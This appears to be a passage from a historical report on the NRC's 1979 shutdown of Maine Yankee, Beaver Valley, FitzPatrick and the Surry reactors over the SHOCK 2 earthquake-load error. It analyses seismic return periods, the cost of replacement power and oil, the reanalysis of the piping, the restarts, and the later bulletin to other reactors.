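Denton told the senators that each of the four sites had a 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 chance per year of shaking that exceeded the SSE, and roughly five times that chance of shaking that exceeded the OBE. He took these figures from existing estimates of peak ground acceleration around the eastern United States. Maine Yankee was at the riskier end of the range because it had the weakest design earthquake and its region has more earthquakes.

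His testimony did not cover the uncertainty in the figures, which the NRC described for Hart. Seismologists who chose different inputs for the same site could disagree by more than a factor of ten, and a study covering the full range of expert opinion might not have been possible with existing methods. The staff therefore interpolated between existing studies and gave broad ranges of return periods. A return period is the average time between earthquakes of a given size or larger, so a 500-year earthquake has about a 1 in 500 chance of occurring in any year.

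| Site | SSE by peak acceleration (years) | SSE by response spectrum (years) | OBE by peak acceleration (years) | OBE by response spectrum (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | over 2,500 | 500–2,500 | 500–2,500 | 80–600 |
| Beaver Valley | 1,000–10,000 | 800–7,000 | 250–2,500 | 150–1,500 |
| FitzPatrick | over 1,000 | 300–4,000 | 400–6,000 | 100–800 |
| Maine Yankee | 250–3,500 | 50–700 | 50–700 | 20–100 |

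Each design earthquake has two return periods because the staff measured it in two ways. One uses only the peak acceleration of the ground. The other uses the whole response spectrum, and the plants' original designers had used a different spectrum shape from the one in the NRC's 1979 guidance. With the newer shape, a smaller earthquake reaches the old design levels, and smaller earthquakes are more common. On that measure, shaking as strong as Maine Yankee's SSE might have a return period of 50 to 700 years. The short end of that range is too frequent for the extreme event that the name "safe shutdown earthquake" suggests.

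The staff regarded the shorter periods as lower bounds. The original designers had also assumed that vibrations in pipes and buildings die away more slowly than engineers assumed in 1979, which raised the calculated stresses and partly made up for the milder spectrum. At Beaver Valley and Surry, where engineers had reanalysed how the soil and buildings move together, the staff concluded that the peak-acceleration figures were more accurate. No such reanalysis existed for Maine Yankee, so its range remained 50 to 3,500 years.

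Denton's testimony holds up fairly well for the other three sites when judged by peak acceleration. For Maine Yankee, even by that measure, the estimates start at once in 250 years, four times as frequent as the worst case he gave the senators.

### What the weak places could withstand

A return period describes only how often ground motion of a given strength is expected. Hart also asked how strong an earthquake would have pushed stresses in the unmodified piping past the allowable limit. The NRC answered that it lacked the information for Surry, FitzPatrick and Maine Yankee, but made a rough estimate for Beaver Valley.

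At Beaver Valley, about 95 percent of the calculated stresses, support loads and nozzle loads would stay within their limits at the full SSE of 0.125g. The other 5 percent might stay within theirs only in weaker shaking, possibly as low as 0.05g, which is slightly below the plant's OBE. The staff matched 0.125g to an earthquake of about magnitude 5.0 that recurs at intervals of thousands of years, and 0.05g to one of about magnitude 4.6 that recurs at intervals of hundreds of years or more.

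The 95 percent estimate depends on some allowances. Many supports passed only after the engineers left out the load from the movement of the pipe's anchors during the SSE, which the current code no longer required. Several snubbers passed only after a reassessment of how much load they could carry. The staff also made the estimate without knowing how far each failing place exceeded its limit.

Emergency cooling depends on particular pipes, and the NRC did not say which systems the weak 5 percent belonged to. If the weak places were scattered, a duplicate system would probably have kept working. If several were on both a coolant pipe and the lines meant to replace its water, an earthquake well below the SSE might have caused the double failure that Denton feared. Beaver Valley eventually needed few repairs, which makes the scattered case more likely, but nobody could have known that in March.

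The NRC also told Hart that it estimated the newly found seismic deficiencies made the overall probability of a core melt at a reactor three to four times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. Even if it was only three times as high, the deficiencies were twice as likely to cause a core melt as all the causes the study had counted combined. The study had put the probability at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, so the corrected figure would be between 1 in 6,700 and 1 in 5,000.

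The NRC did not explain how it reached its estimate, which looks pessimistic when compared with the agency's own return periods for earthquakes. The estimated increase in the risk of a core melt is alone at least 1 in 10,000 a year. At Surry, the study's model plant, the NRC expected an earthquake as large as the SSE less than once in 2,500 years, judged by peak acceleration. If only earthquakes of that size or larger did the damage, at least a quarter of them would have had to melt the core. Using the shortest return period based on the spectrum, 500 years, lowers the proportion to about one in twenty. Smaller earthquakes may account for some of the increase, but the NRC's answer does not settle whether they do.

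The baseline was also doubtful. According to Time's *Three Mile Island Nuclear Nightmare*, a group of scientists led by the physicist Harold Lewis had already convinced the NRC that the study lacked enough statistical support, though it was not necessarily wrong. The three- to fourfold figure is best read as the staff's opinion that the error mattered a good deal.

### The earthquake of 17 April

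At 9.34 p.m. on 17 April 1979, five weeks after the orders, an earthquake of magnitude 4.0 struck near Brunswick, Maine, about 10 kilometres from Maine Yankee. People felt it over much of New England, but it did no damage. Staff in the plant's control room felt it, but those in the containment building did not. About thirty aftershocks followed in the first day, the largest of magnitude 2.8.

The NRC concluded that the shaking at Maine Yankee had not exceeded the plant's operating basis earthquake (OBE). The intensity people reported was too low, and the earthquake had not triggered the site's one working strong-motion recorder, which was set to start at 0.01g of vertical acceleration. That is less than a third of the OBE's vertical component of about 0.033g. If the plant had been generating that night, the rules would have allowed it to keep running.

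The April earthquake showed that the area was not free of earthquakes. The NRC told Hart that another earthquake of the same size, closer to the plant, might equal or exceed the OBE. By the spectrum measure, the OBE at Maine Yankee corresponds to about magnitude 4.0, with a return period of 20 to 100 years, so the April earthquake was roughly what the staff's table predicted for the region. It is much weaker evidence about the SSE, which is twice as strong.

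### The price of replacement electricity

Commissioner Bradford asked what the shutdown would cost, and on 15 March Kenneke (1979) gave him a first estimate in *Preliminary Assessment*. He assumed that the reactors would have run at nearly full output, and that running costs per kilowatt-hour were 8 mills for nuclear power, 15 for coal and 30 for oil (a mill is a tenth of a cent). Replacing each reactor's output would then cost about $13 million a month with oil, but only about $4 million with coal. The cost therefore depended far more on the replacement fuel than on the size of the reactor.

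Kenneke also made what he called very rough estimates of the effect on household bills. If the utilities passed on the whole cost, an average residential customer would at first pay an extra $3.40 a month in New England, $2.45 in the area served by Surry's owner, and 75 cents in New York. He added that the utilities or Stone and Webster might bear the cost instead.

The cost figures the NRC later sent to Hart came from the utilities. Maine Yankee, at 830 megawatts and 95 percent output, would have produced about 18,900 megawatt-hours a day. Oil cost 27 mills per kilowatt-hour and nuclear fuel 3.3, so replacing that power with oil cost an extra $23.70 per megawatt-hour, or about $450,000 a day. The estimates for Surry 1 and FitzPatrick were lower because their owners assumed 75 percent output. Beaver Valley's was much lower because Duquesne Light and its partners could burn coal. There was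 no estimate for Surry 2, which was already down for repairs.

The totals in the table are this report's own calculations, not NRC figures. They are these daily costs multiplied by the number of days from 15 March, when the last plant was due to be in cold shutdown, to the day the NRC ended its order or, at Surry 1, permitted operation.

| Reactor | Main replacement | Net cost per day | Days | Total |
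|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | Oil | $450,000 | 70 (to 24 May) | $31.5 million |
| FitzPatrick | Oil | $330,000 | 152 (to 14 August) | $50.2 million |
| Surry 1 | Oil | $340,000 | 160 (to 22 August) | $54.4 million |
| Beaver Valley 1 | Coal | $160,000 | about 150 (to August) | $24.0 million |
| All four | | | | about $160 million |

The sum, in 1979 dollars, could be too low or too high. It leaves out the engineering work in Boston, the repairs, and the time a plant needs to return to power after the NRC releases it. FitzPatrick had run at 91 percent of capacity in February, well above the 75 percent assumed in its cost estimate, and Kenneke put the cost at full output at $435,000 a day. The price of oil was also rising. On the other hand, Beaver Valley's owner might have used the spring to refuel, and the other reactors would probably have stopped at some point in those five months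 anyway.

For consumers, the shutdown affected the price of electricity more than the supply. On 13 March Denton had warned of possible local shortages, but the regional power pools had plenty of spare capacity. Without Maine Yankee, and after planned outages, New England expected to have 2,896 megawatts more than its summer demand of 15,569. New York, without FitzPatrick, expected 6,639 megawatts more than its demand of 21,450. Kenneke cautioned that nobody had calculated how likely unplanned outages were to use up these reserves.

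### Why the oil figures disagree

The shutdown came during the oil crisis that followed the Iranian revolution, so the extra oil it required attracted as much attention as the financial cost. Published figures range from about 60,000 to 180,000 barrels a day, mostly because the sources counted different things.

The lowest estimate of the oil needed to replace the output of all five plants is the Associated Press figure in the Fort Myers News-Press, 60,126 barrels a day. That works out at 1.6 megawatt-hours of electricity per barrel, which is about the heat in a barrel of oil. A power station turns only about a third of that heat into electricity, and the figures the utilities gave the NRC imply 0.6 to 0.7 megawatt-hours per barrel. The reporter, or the official who supplied the number, probably left out the heat lost in generation.

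The NRC's figures for Hart add up to 75,000 barrels of oil a day: 28,000 for Maine Yankee, 24,000 for FitzPatrick and 23,000 for Surry 1. The NRC left out Beaver Valley because coal replaced its output. The Energy Department's Economic Regulatory Administration objected. It believed that the country's coal stations were already fully used, so if Duquesne Light kept more coal power for itself, another region would receive less and have to burn oil instead. It therefore attributed 23,400 barrels a day to Beaver Valley, and its estimates for the four reactors, all at 65 percent output, total about 92,000. Kenneke reported this argument without endorsing it. The argument is sound if no coal station had spare capacity. Otherwise, the agency's estimate is too high.

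Devanney gives 180,000 barrels. The Energy Department's figures for the five reactors add up to about 114,000 barrels at 65 percent output, or 175,000 at full output, if its figure for a Surry unit is counted twice to include Surry 2. Devanney's number therefore fits five reactors running continuously at full output, although two of them were already off line.

The best figures for the oil that the utilities themselves burned come from the NRC, which put it at 75,000 barrels a day until late May and 47,000 after Maine Yankee's release. That comes to about 9.3 million barrels over the whole shutdown, so each extra dollar per barrel would have added about $9.3 million to the bill.

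Well after the five plants restarted, people still disagreed about how much oil a reactor saves. At a U.S. House hearing in December 1980, the opening speaker contrasted the nuclear industry's claim that its plants displaced 548 million barrels a year with a study's estimate of 67 million to 108 million.

### Seventy days at Maine Yankee

Danger and cost are easiest to compare at Maine Yankee, because its shutdown was short and its earthquakes were the most frequent. The plant was shut down for 70 days, or 0.19 of a year. If shaking at the SSE level occurs on average once every 3,500 years, the chance of it in that time is about 1 in 18,000. If it occurs every 250 years, the chance is about 1 in 1,300, and at 50 years, the shortest figure in the NRC's table, it is about 1 in 260. Avoiding that risk cost about $32 million.

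In purely financial terms, the shutdown was worthwhile only if an SSE would have done enough additional harm at the running plant compared with a plant in cold shutdown. Dividing the shutdown's cost by the chance of an SSE puts that additional harm at an average of $8 billion if the chance was 1 in 260, or about $570 billion if it was 1 in 18,000. These are averages over every such earthquake, including those that break nothing. If only one in ten led to a severe accident, each of those accidents would have to cost ten times as much. On money alone, the case for shutting Maine Yankee is weak unless one takes the most pessimistic figures throughout.

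However, 1 in 260 is the chance of the earthquake, not of a pipe failure. The NRC warned Hart that its return periods described only the earthquake, not the strength of any component. A pipe can exceed its allowable stress without breaking, and a break does not melt the core if the emergency cooling works, so an accident is less likely than the earthquake.

The error could also make a failure more likely than an SSE, because an undersized support might fail at half the SSE, and earthquakes of that size are more frequent. At Maine Yankee the OBE was half the SSE, and at its shortest return period, 20 years, it had about a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in seventy days. Only a reanalysis of the pipes could show which of these effects was larger, and at Maine Yankee the new calculations showed that the pipes needed no changes.

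### The argument over weighing the two

Neither the licensees nor the NRC staff made a comparison like this at the time. The agency did count the cost of shutdowns in its environmental reviews before licensing a plant. Those reviews compared nuclear power with coal and allowed for unplanned outages, including those for safety reasons. The agency did not make such a comparison for any particular shutdown.

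Several critics objected to the shutdown. FitzPatrick's owner complained of the harm it was doing, and Stone and Webster's witnesses argued for their alternatives. A couple wrote to President Carter on 18 March that an earthquake strong enough to damage the reactors was extremely unlikely. They argued that such an earthquake would kill far more people by collapsing buildings and bridges, yet nobody was closing those. They asked the government to spread the repairs over a reasonable period.

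Devanney, writing decades later, makes the fullest case against the shutdown. He estimates its cost at $350 million, based on 180,000 barrels of oil a day at $20 for about three months, and weighs this against a possible failure of pipe supports in the largest earthquake on record. He concludes that any sane analysis would have kept the plants running and strengthened the supports, if necessary, at the next planned outage. He also quotes the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, as telling a Senate hearing that the shutdown would cost consumers "an arm and a leg", and reports that Hendrie said nobody had tried to calculate the price. That was true when the NRC decided on the shutdown. But if Hendrie was speaking at the hearing of 16 March, an estimate already existed, because Kenneke had sent one to Bradford the day before, with a copy to Hendrie.

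Devanney's total is about twice the $160 million above. He counts reactors that were already off line and does not subtract the cost of the nuclear fuel that the shutdown saved, but he assumes a shorter shutdown than three of the plants had. Even the lower total is a lot to spend on a hazard that nobody had measured, so correcting his figure does not refute his argument.

His description of the hazard is more open to challenge. The NRC's estimate for Beaver Valley suggests that some places would have exceeded their limits at 0.05g, less than half the design earthquake, so the danger did not depend on the largest earthquake on record.

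The critics' best technical argument was the strength that designers build into a nuclear plant, and Denton himself supplied much of the evidence for it. In his testimony of 21 March he gave these examples:

- Analysts assumed that the soil under Beaver Valley and Surry absorbed much less vibration than the 30 to 50 percent of critical damping that studies had found.
- They gave both horizontal components of the earthquake the same intensity, and applied the strongest floor shaking to every support of a pipe.
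- Steel suppliers deliberately delivered metal stronger than the code minimum, so as not to have a shipment rejected.
- Designers picked beams and pipes from standard sizes, which were often larger than the calculation called for.
- Pipes can stretch a little beyond their elastic range, which may cut the effective acceleration by as much as a third.

Denton's comparison with hospitals and schools, which engineers design 8 to 20 times less conservatively, gives a sense of the scale. Devanney puts the loads from the faulty program at one-third to one-sixth of what they should have been. If both men are right, a support with a sixfold error would still be somewhat stronger, relative to the earthquake, than an ordinary hospital. (Denton's ratio covers the whole design process and not any single support, so this is only indicative.)

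The caution helps less than it seems to, because some of it enters the calculation before the error. A severe spectrum increases every load in the same proportion, so opposite loads still cancel. In mode 1 of the invented example, SHOCK 2's method gives a load of 20 and SRSS gives 100, so a support designed for 20 would be strong enough only if the other assumptions overstated the shaking at least fivefold. Stronger steel and standard sizes are a better defence because they come after the calculation. A designer still installs an ordinary beam where the calculated load is nearly zero, although nobody had measured how much of this reserve was left.

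FitzPatrick's owner cited the good record of boiling water reactors in Japanese earthquakes. But the NRC told Hart that it knew of no plant exported from the United States whose designers had used Stone and Webster's faulty program, so the Japanese record is little evidence of how supports made too weak by the program would perform. The owner also claimed that the site was seismically inactive. The NRC's ranges of return periods for FitzPatrick's SSE begin at 300 years by spectrum and 1,000 by peak acceleration, which makes such an earthquake rare but not negligible.

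Denton replied to the couple in June that serious radioactive contamination had to be prevented whether or not the same earthquake damaged populated areas. This reasonably answers their point about buildings, because a release would add to the disaster and could hamper the rescue. It does not address their request to spread the repairs over time.

The critics had a stronger point on that request than Denton acknowledged. He wrote in reply to the company president in Maine that the pipes might be overstressed in earthquakes that "could reasonably be expected" during the plants' lifetimes. A lifetime is the right period for designing a plant, but the decision whether to run it while engineers redo the calculations should rest on the risk over a few months, when a large earthquake is far less likely. The staff never published an estimate for that shorter period.

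Such an estimate probably would not have settled the matter, because a range of 50 to 3,500 years for one plant's SSE could support either side and the consequences of a severe earthquake were hard to predict. The Commission's lawyers had also advised in March that it could not trade basic safety against the price of oil. The proposal to wait for the next outage also depended on knowing which supports to strengthen.

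In April, Kenneke suggested a middle course. He told the commissioners they might ask the staff whether, before all the analyses were done, the completed ones could give enough confidence in the remaining pipes to justify interim operation. The commission could then have used the evidence from the reruns without waiting for the last of them, and the cost of each further week of shutdown would have been easy to state.

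## Reanalysis, repairs and restart

Before restarting, each licensee had to recalculate the earthquake loads on its pipes with a program that did not let loads cancel each other. Stone and Webster had two candidates, NUPIPE and PIPESTRESS with a newer subroutine called SHOCK 3. Having just seen the risk of relying on designers to verify their own programs, the NRC staff tested the replacements this time, while engineers in Boston were already using them.

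On 22 March, in *Review of Five Shut-Down Plants*, Denton (1979) assigned a review team to each of the four sites and told his division directors to relieve the teams' members of all other work. Each team included someone from EG&G, an outside contractor. Denton assigned a separate pair, Hartzman of the NRC and Reich of Brookhaven National Laboratory, to check the programs, because any fault they found would affect the review of every plant.

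### Checking the replacement programs

The NRC told Hart that it checked the programs in three ways. Its staff read parts of the FORTRAN source code to see how each program combined loads. The licensees or their contractors ran the programs on benchmark problems involving model piping systems of varying complexity, which Brookhaven had solved independently. Each plant also submitted a problem from its own piping, with the solution, and Brookhaven solved it again.

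Brookhaven had a head start because the staff had spent four years on a benchmark programme, begun in 1974, that had already produced five published problems. Kenneke reported on 12 April that verification of NUPIPE and SHOCK 3 had been going on for several weeks. He expected the benchmark runs to finish around 20 April, about a month after the work began.

For Maine Yankee, Stone and Webster submitted a typical piping problem, number 803. Brookhaven solved it with a different program, EPIPE. According to the NRC safety evaluation, the two sets of frequencies, displacements, forces and stresses differed by no more than 10 percent, which the staff considered within the accuracy of the analysis. Hand calculations were also used to check how SHOCK 3 combined the modes.

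The listings showed that NUPIPE followed Regulatory Guide 1.92. SHOCK 3 used a more conservative rule. Within each mode, it combined the two horizontal loads by SRSS, then added the absolute value of the vertical load. If direction 2 in the earlier invented example is vertical, this rule gives 140 in mode 1, compared with 100 by SRSS and 20 by SHOCK 2.

Reading the listing was the most direct of the three checks, since SHOCK 2's error was a rule that anyone could have found there. The comparison with Brookhaven tested the rest of the calculation. But Brookhaven was solving a problem that Stone and Webster had already set up, so agreement could show that the program calculated correctly, though not that the valves weighed what the model assumed or that the supports stood where the drawings put them.

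Stone and Webster had used a still older subroutine, SHOCK 1, for about 86 of Maine Yankee's piping problems. SHOCK 1 could not contain SHOCK 2's error, because it calculated only the loads parallel to each direction of shaking, which left no loads to cancel one another. But the firm had used four versions of SHOCK 1, and the staff had documentation for only the last.

On 10 May the licensee reported finding the listing of an early version of the program, which seemed to calculate natural frequencies incorrectly. An incorrect frequency corresponds to the wrong point on the response spectrum, so the calculated load may be too high or too low. The listed version was a development version that Stone and Webster had never used for Maine Yankee, but the three undocumented versions, used for about 76 problems, might have had the same error.

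The staff instead compared results. The licensee had rerun ten of the 76 problems with the documented version of SHOCK 1, and three of those with NUPIPE as well. All the stresses stayed within the plant's limits, and the shifts in frequency looked random. The staff accepted this and let the licensee rerun the remaining problems within 60 days of restart. This was more lenient than the March orders, which had shut down Maine Yankee for lack of a valid calculation. The difference was that the staff now had a sample from the plant itself, though only three problems in it had been run with a program that met current standards.

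The NRC told Hart that it was extending the checks to piping programs used by other licensees. It still did not specifically review programs for buildings and other structures. Designers could justify such a program by matching its results to those of a similar independent program, hand calculations or experiments. They could also use a recognised public program with a long enough history of use "without further demonstration". If that last rule had covered piping, designers might well have been allowed to use ADLPIPE, despite its algebraic summation.

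### Two levels of reanalysis

The licensees first reran the SHOCK 2 problems with NUPIPE or SHOCK 3 under each plant's original design assumptions. Kenneke counted more than 200 of these runs across the five reactors. The computing was quick, and he thought most of it was probably over by mid-April. The engineers' work took longer because Stone and Webster had to go through each run in detail before the licensee and then the NRC staff reviewed it. Engineers also spent a good deal of time checking that the input matched the drawings.

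When a pipe or support exceeded its limit, the licensees refined the calculation before committing to new hardware, perhaps because they feared a hearing. Nobody requested a hearing at Maine Yankee or either Surry unit, though all three needed physical changes. According to the NRC order ending the Maine Yankee shutdown, the New Hampshire Legislative Utility Consumers' Council asked to take part in any proceeding there but did not request a hearing.

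The refinements varied by site. Kenneke mentioned time-history analysis, but a better model of the ground mattered most at Beaver Valley and Surry, the sites built on soil.

### Crediting the soil

A building on hard rock moves more or less with the rock. A heavy building on soil tilts back and forth and presses into the ground, sending vibrations back into the soil. The soil also absorbs energy as it deforms. This lost energy does not reach the floors, so the pipes shake less. Engineers call this exchange soil-structure interaction.

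Engineers measure the loss of vibration energy as damping, usually as a percentage of critical damping, the amount that would return a displaced object to rest without swinging past its starting point. A free swing shrinks by about 6 percent in each cycle at 1 percent damping and by about 86 percent at 30 percent. The original designers of Beaver Valley and Surry had assumed far too little damping in the soil, so their calculations overestimated how hard the buildings would shake.

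Virginia Electric and Power Company, Surry's owner, asked to use the newer method at the end of March. In *Position for Resolution of NRC Order-to-Show-Cause of March 13, 1979*, its vice president Spencer (1979) pointed out that the NRC had already approved soil-structure interaction for Surry 3 and 4, two more units planned for the same site. This was a strong argument because the ground was the same and the NRC had made its decision before any plant's restart depended on the method.

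The reanalysis could still be too lenient in two ways. The licensees wanted to use the new method on pipes that had failed under the old one, so an error in it could change a result only from fail to pass. An engineer could also combine the lenient parts of two standards. The original designers had used a mild response spectrum but partly made up for it by assuming low damping, such as 0.5 to 1 percent for pipes at Surry. An engineer who kept that spectrum and used the higher modern damping would lose this compensation. The staff therefore required the licensees to compare their results with an analysis that used both the current spectrum and current damping. The NRC reported that the response of the buildings and their equipment was essentially the same either way.

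On 25 May the staff approved soil-structure interaction for Surry on condition that the engineers increase the calculated inertia forces (the forces from the pipe's own shaking mass) by 50 percent on every pipe run. The new method therefore helped the licensee only where it cut those forces by more than a third. For the later OBE calculations, the NRC engineers accepted an increase of 25 percent, based on how much soil properties might reasonably vary. They added a condition about damping, because soil that deforms less also absorbs less energy.

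FitzPatrick and Maine Yankee stood on rock, so this method did not apply to them. The NRC reviewed their original design earthquakes and damping values, found them acceptable, and limited the reanalysis to the pipes.

### Five restarts

The rough restart dates that Kenneke gave the commissioners in April all proved too early. They were for a "truly 'best case'" in which the staff found no major problems, nobody held a hearing and no plant needed new hardware.

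| Reactor | SHOCK 2 analyses | Physical changes | April forecast | NRC permission to restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | 39, of which 19 safety-related | 2 supports stiffened | End of April | 24 May 1979 |
| Beaver Valley 1 | 69 piping systems | 8 supports modified, plus added snubbers | Mid to late May | August 1979 |
| FitzPatrick | 95 | No count in the NRC's answers to Hart | Late May or early June | 14 August 1979 |
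| Surry 1 | 63 | Hardware changes in 19 analyses | Late May or early June | 22 August 1979 |
| Surry 2 | 62 | Hardware changes in 17 analyses | None | 26 March 1980 |

The counts for Maine Yankee and Surry had grown since Kenneke's April paper.

Maine Yankee's licensee reported on 2 April that it had finished the recalculation and that the plant needed no modifications. It had reanalysed some of the smaller pipes by Stone and Webster's static method. For a plant with an SSE of 0.1g, the method assumed a sideways load of 2.86 times the pipe's weight and a vertical load two-thirds as large. On 13 April the licensee corrected its report, saying that two supports in the containment spray system needed work. Their base plates, which fix the supports to the building, were more flexible than the original calculation had assumed. Workers welded two stiffeners to each plate and finished the job by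 19 April.

The NRC then took until 24 May to finish its review. The plant was shut down for 70 days, 52 of them after the licensee's first answer. Some of that time was spent on the SHOCK 1 problem, and some on supports whose drawings did not match what an inspector found in the plant. The licensee later confirmed that it had used updated drawings for its calculations.

On 2 May a local group, Safe Power for Maine, and a resident, Nancy Crane DeWick, asked the NRC to keep the plant closed until its owner had analysed the lopsided forces that a coolant pipe break would put on the reactor vessel. They argued that a continued shutdown would give the owner an incentive to finish the analysis, and that the area lacked a proper evacuation plan. Denton refused in June, a month after the restart.

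In its *Request to Modify the Commission's March 13, 1979 "Order to Show Cause"*, Beaver Valley's owner, Duquesne Light, proposed to restart the reactor, use its remaining fuel (an estimated six to seven weeks' worth), and then modify about two dozen cooling-water supports during the refuelling outage. Before restart, every pipe and support had to meet its limits for the SSE. The work for the smaller OBE could wait, since the main risk of postponing it was that a moderate earthquake might force the plant to shut down.

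The NRC's interim tally for Beaver Valley was six supports to modify, three snubbers to add and at least one branch connection to reinforce. The fourth revision of Stone & Webster's *Report on the Reanalysis of Safety-Related Piping Systems* (1979), dated 3 August, raised the number of modified supports to eight, out of 1,060. Of the rest, 666 passed, and 386 were acceptable only when the engineers left the movement of the pipe's anchors out of the calculation or allowed a snubber to carry a higher load once.

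Stone and Webster explained seven of the modifications. Four restored a support to its original design, one strengthened a support that had been marginal from the start, and two dealt with a weld and a steel member that the earthquake would overstress. The company also added two snubbers to relieve overstressed pipes, put in a new support to protect an overloaded lug, and removed one support so that those nearby could carry the load better.

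Duquesne Light was still using the interim standards in September 1980, when it wrote to the NRC that it was judging discrepancies between the plant and its drawings against the criteria in the August 1979 report. It had meanwhile dealt with the small pipes that started the affair. It lacked the design information to check them against, so it decided to use a computer to analyse all the safety piping that its designers had originally analysed without one, mainly pipes between two and a half and six inches in diameter. According to a later filing with the NRC, this took 128 piping drawings.

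FitzPatrick had the most computer runs and had made the least progress by April. Its owner had also spent part of the spring arguing that the NRC should rescind the order. The plant restarted more than two months later than Kenneke had forecast, about as late as Beaver Valley and Surry 1.

At Surry, Virginia Electric told Denton that the reanalysis had affected Unit 1's piping only slightly and asked to start up immediately. Denton did not agree at once, but in August he told the commissioners that he hoped to let the plant restart in the week of 6 August (*Draft Order and Safety Evaluation Relating to Surry Unit No. 1 Operation*, Denton 1979). The draft order required Virginia Electric first to finish 46 supports on safety injection, containment spray and other priority systems. The company had finished them by the time the NRC issued its *Order* on 22 August.

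According to that order, 19 of the 63 analyses led to hardware changes, but only four did so because of earthquake stress on supports. The other 15 led to changes because of heat stresses, differences in modelling, or supports that did not match the drawings. The licensee modified 66 of the 487 supports inside the containment building, only a few of them because their loads had risen significantly.

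Outside containment, the licensee had reanalysed 80 of 518 supports by 21 July and found that five needed changes. After finishing the 46 priority supports, it restarted with nearly 400 still to check and 60 days to check them. If it found a support with less than twice the strength needed, it had to tell the NRC within 24 hours and treat the affected system as out of service unless further analysis cleared it. It also had to shut the reactor down after any shaking above 0.01g, a seventh of the OBE, and inspect the piping it had not yet cleared for the OBE.

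Surry 2 stayed shut until 1980, at first for steam generator repairs. The NRC's *Order* releasing it required all the modifications to be finished before startup. Seven of Unit 2's 62 analyses led to changes because of earthquake stress, compared with four at Unit 1. Inside containment, about half the modified supports were changed because their loads had increased significantly, and outside it 81 of 220 supports needed work. The corrected loads affected more supports at Unit 2 than at Unit 1, although both units had the same designer, design earthquake and faulty program.

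### Whether the results justified the orders

The reanalysis confirmed that the use of SHOCK 2 had left parts of some plants too weak to meet the limits in their licences. Beaver Valley needed snubbers to protect its pipes, and both Surry units needed stronger supports for earthquake loads. These three reactors, for which Denton's evidence had been best, had failed the standard he applied in March.

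The shutdown orders are hard to defend in the case of Maine Yankee. The NRC had thought the plant used the faulty method extensively, but the reanalysis found it in only 19 safety-related analyses. None of these led to a change that the NRC attributed to algebraic summation, because the two supports that were stiffened had a different fault. If the NRC had given the owner three weeks to produce its calculations while the plant ran, it would have received the same results on 2 April. It would still have had to decide whether to trust them, and its doubts about the older programs took weeks to settle.

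The small number of repairs elsewhere is weaker evidence against the orders than it looks, because the tallies count only the places that still failed after the engineers had taken account of the soil, left out certain loads and allowed higher loads on snubbers. They do not show how many pipes and supports failed the first rerun, whose results are the most comparable to what the staff saw in Boston on 12 March. Many supports at Beaver Valley passed in August under rules that nobody had approved for the plant in March.

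Part of the explanation is that two errors had partly offset each other. The original building analysis at the soil sites overestimated how hard the floors shook, while SHOCK 2 underestimated the effect on the pipes. The owners were lucky, because the overestimate applied to the whole building while the cancellation in SHOCK 2 affected particular supports at random, so one could not reliably make up for the other.

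The results suggest that the physical danger was smaller than the shutdown orders implied. At Surry 1, by the end of July, all but four of the 487 supports inside containment had at least twice the strength needed to avoid outright failure. In discussing Maine Yankee's margins, the NRC staff also cited an Esso refinery in Managua, Nicaragua, that was designed by ordinary codes for perhaps 0.05g to 0.08g and kept running through an earthquake measured at 0.35g. But the staff's argument applied to a plant "properly designed" for its earthquake, and until the stresses were recalculated, nobody could say whether any of the five plants met that condition.

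The repairs at Surry 1 also uncovered unexpected faults unrelated to the earthquake error. These faults led to almost four times as many hardware changes as the error did, in some cases because supports did not match their drawings. Brookhaven's checks could not have found them, because Brookhaven tested the programs and not the plant. Finding the faults was a benefit of the shutdown, though a routine inspection might have found them without stopping a reactor.

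The NRC's reasons for releasing Surry 1 resemble the critics' case in March. The agency allowed the remaining supports outside containment to wait partly because an earthquake approaching the SSE was "very unlikely" within 60 days. By the peak-acceleration estimate for Surry, the chance was less than 1 in 15,000 over those 60 days and less than 1 in 5,700 over the five months the plant had been shut, which is also low. The difference in August was that the staff had results for every support inside containment, where a broken pipe could drain the reactor, and could use them to judge the rest.

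## Why other reactors kept running, and what the NRC did later

When the NRC let Surry 1 restart in August 1979, it knew of twenty other operating reactors whose designers had added earthquake loads with their positive or negative signs. It had not ordered any of them to shut down. At most of these reactors, the designers had used the method on only a few pipes, but at four they had used it extensively.

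### What Bulletin 79-07 found

The staff believed at first that the error affected only the five reactors it had shut down. It then learned that Westinghouse had also used a program with algebraic summation, and on 14 April it sent Bulletin 79-07 to every holder of an operating licence or construction permit. The NRC asked for four things:

- a list of the safety piping that designers had analysed with a faulty method
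- complete listings of the relevant parts of each program
- an account of how somebody had checked every piping program, either on benchmark problems or against another program
- a plan and schedule for reanalysing the affected pipes as workers had actually built them

Licensees of operating reactors had ten days to reply, and permit holders had 45.

The NRC also asked each licensee to estimate how much the error reduced its plant's ability to withstand an earthquake in the meantime. A licensee could therefore admit the error and argue for continued operation in the same letter. The owners of the five reactors did not have that chance before the March orders.

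The staff reported the results to Hendrie and Commissioner Victor Gilinsky on 28 June, at a meeting recorded in an uncorrected transcript, *Briefing on Seismic Design Capability of Operating Reactors* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1979). The stress calculations for twenty-five operating reactors, including the original five, had used algebraic summation. Besides SHOCK 2 and ADLPIPE, the staff had found the method in Westinghouse's WESTDYN, General Electric's DAPS, and the Franklin Institute's PIPDYN 2.

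Gilinsky found it odd that so many expert organisations had made the same mistake. Bill Russell, who managed the staff's work on the five shut plants, said that WESTDYN had evolved from ADLPIPE but that, as far as he knew, the other three programs had separate origins. Larry Shao, who was helping the staff with seismic questions, added that dynamic analysis had been new at the time and that people were trying out methods.

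In the bulletin's third request, the NRC accepted comparison with another piping program as a check. That check could have missed the error, because two of these programs could have given similar results when both contained it.

In October the NRC gave Senator Hart a table of all 25 reactors. The twenty that had not received orders fall into these groups:

| Reactors | Use of algebraic summation | Shutdown | Reanalysis at 5 October 1979 |
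|---|---|---|---|
| Brunswick 1 and 2 | Extensive | Voluntary | Complete |
| Salem 1 | Extensive | Immediate action letter | In progress, with modifications |
| Indian Point 3 | Extensive | None for this error; later shut to refuel | Due before restart, expected in mid-December |
| Pilgrim 1 | Recirculation and main steam lines | Required by its licence because of faulty snubbers | Complete |
| Cook 1 and 2, Robinson 2, Turkey Point 3 and 4, Zion 1 and 2 | Main reactor coolant loop; at Cook, also some lines inside containment | None | Complete |
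| Cooper, Ginna, Millstone 1 and 2, Nine Mile Point 1 | From one to seven systems each | None | Complete |
| Indian Point 2 | Ten lines | None | Finished by the licensee; NRC report in preparation |
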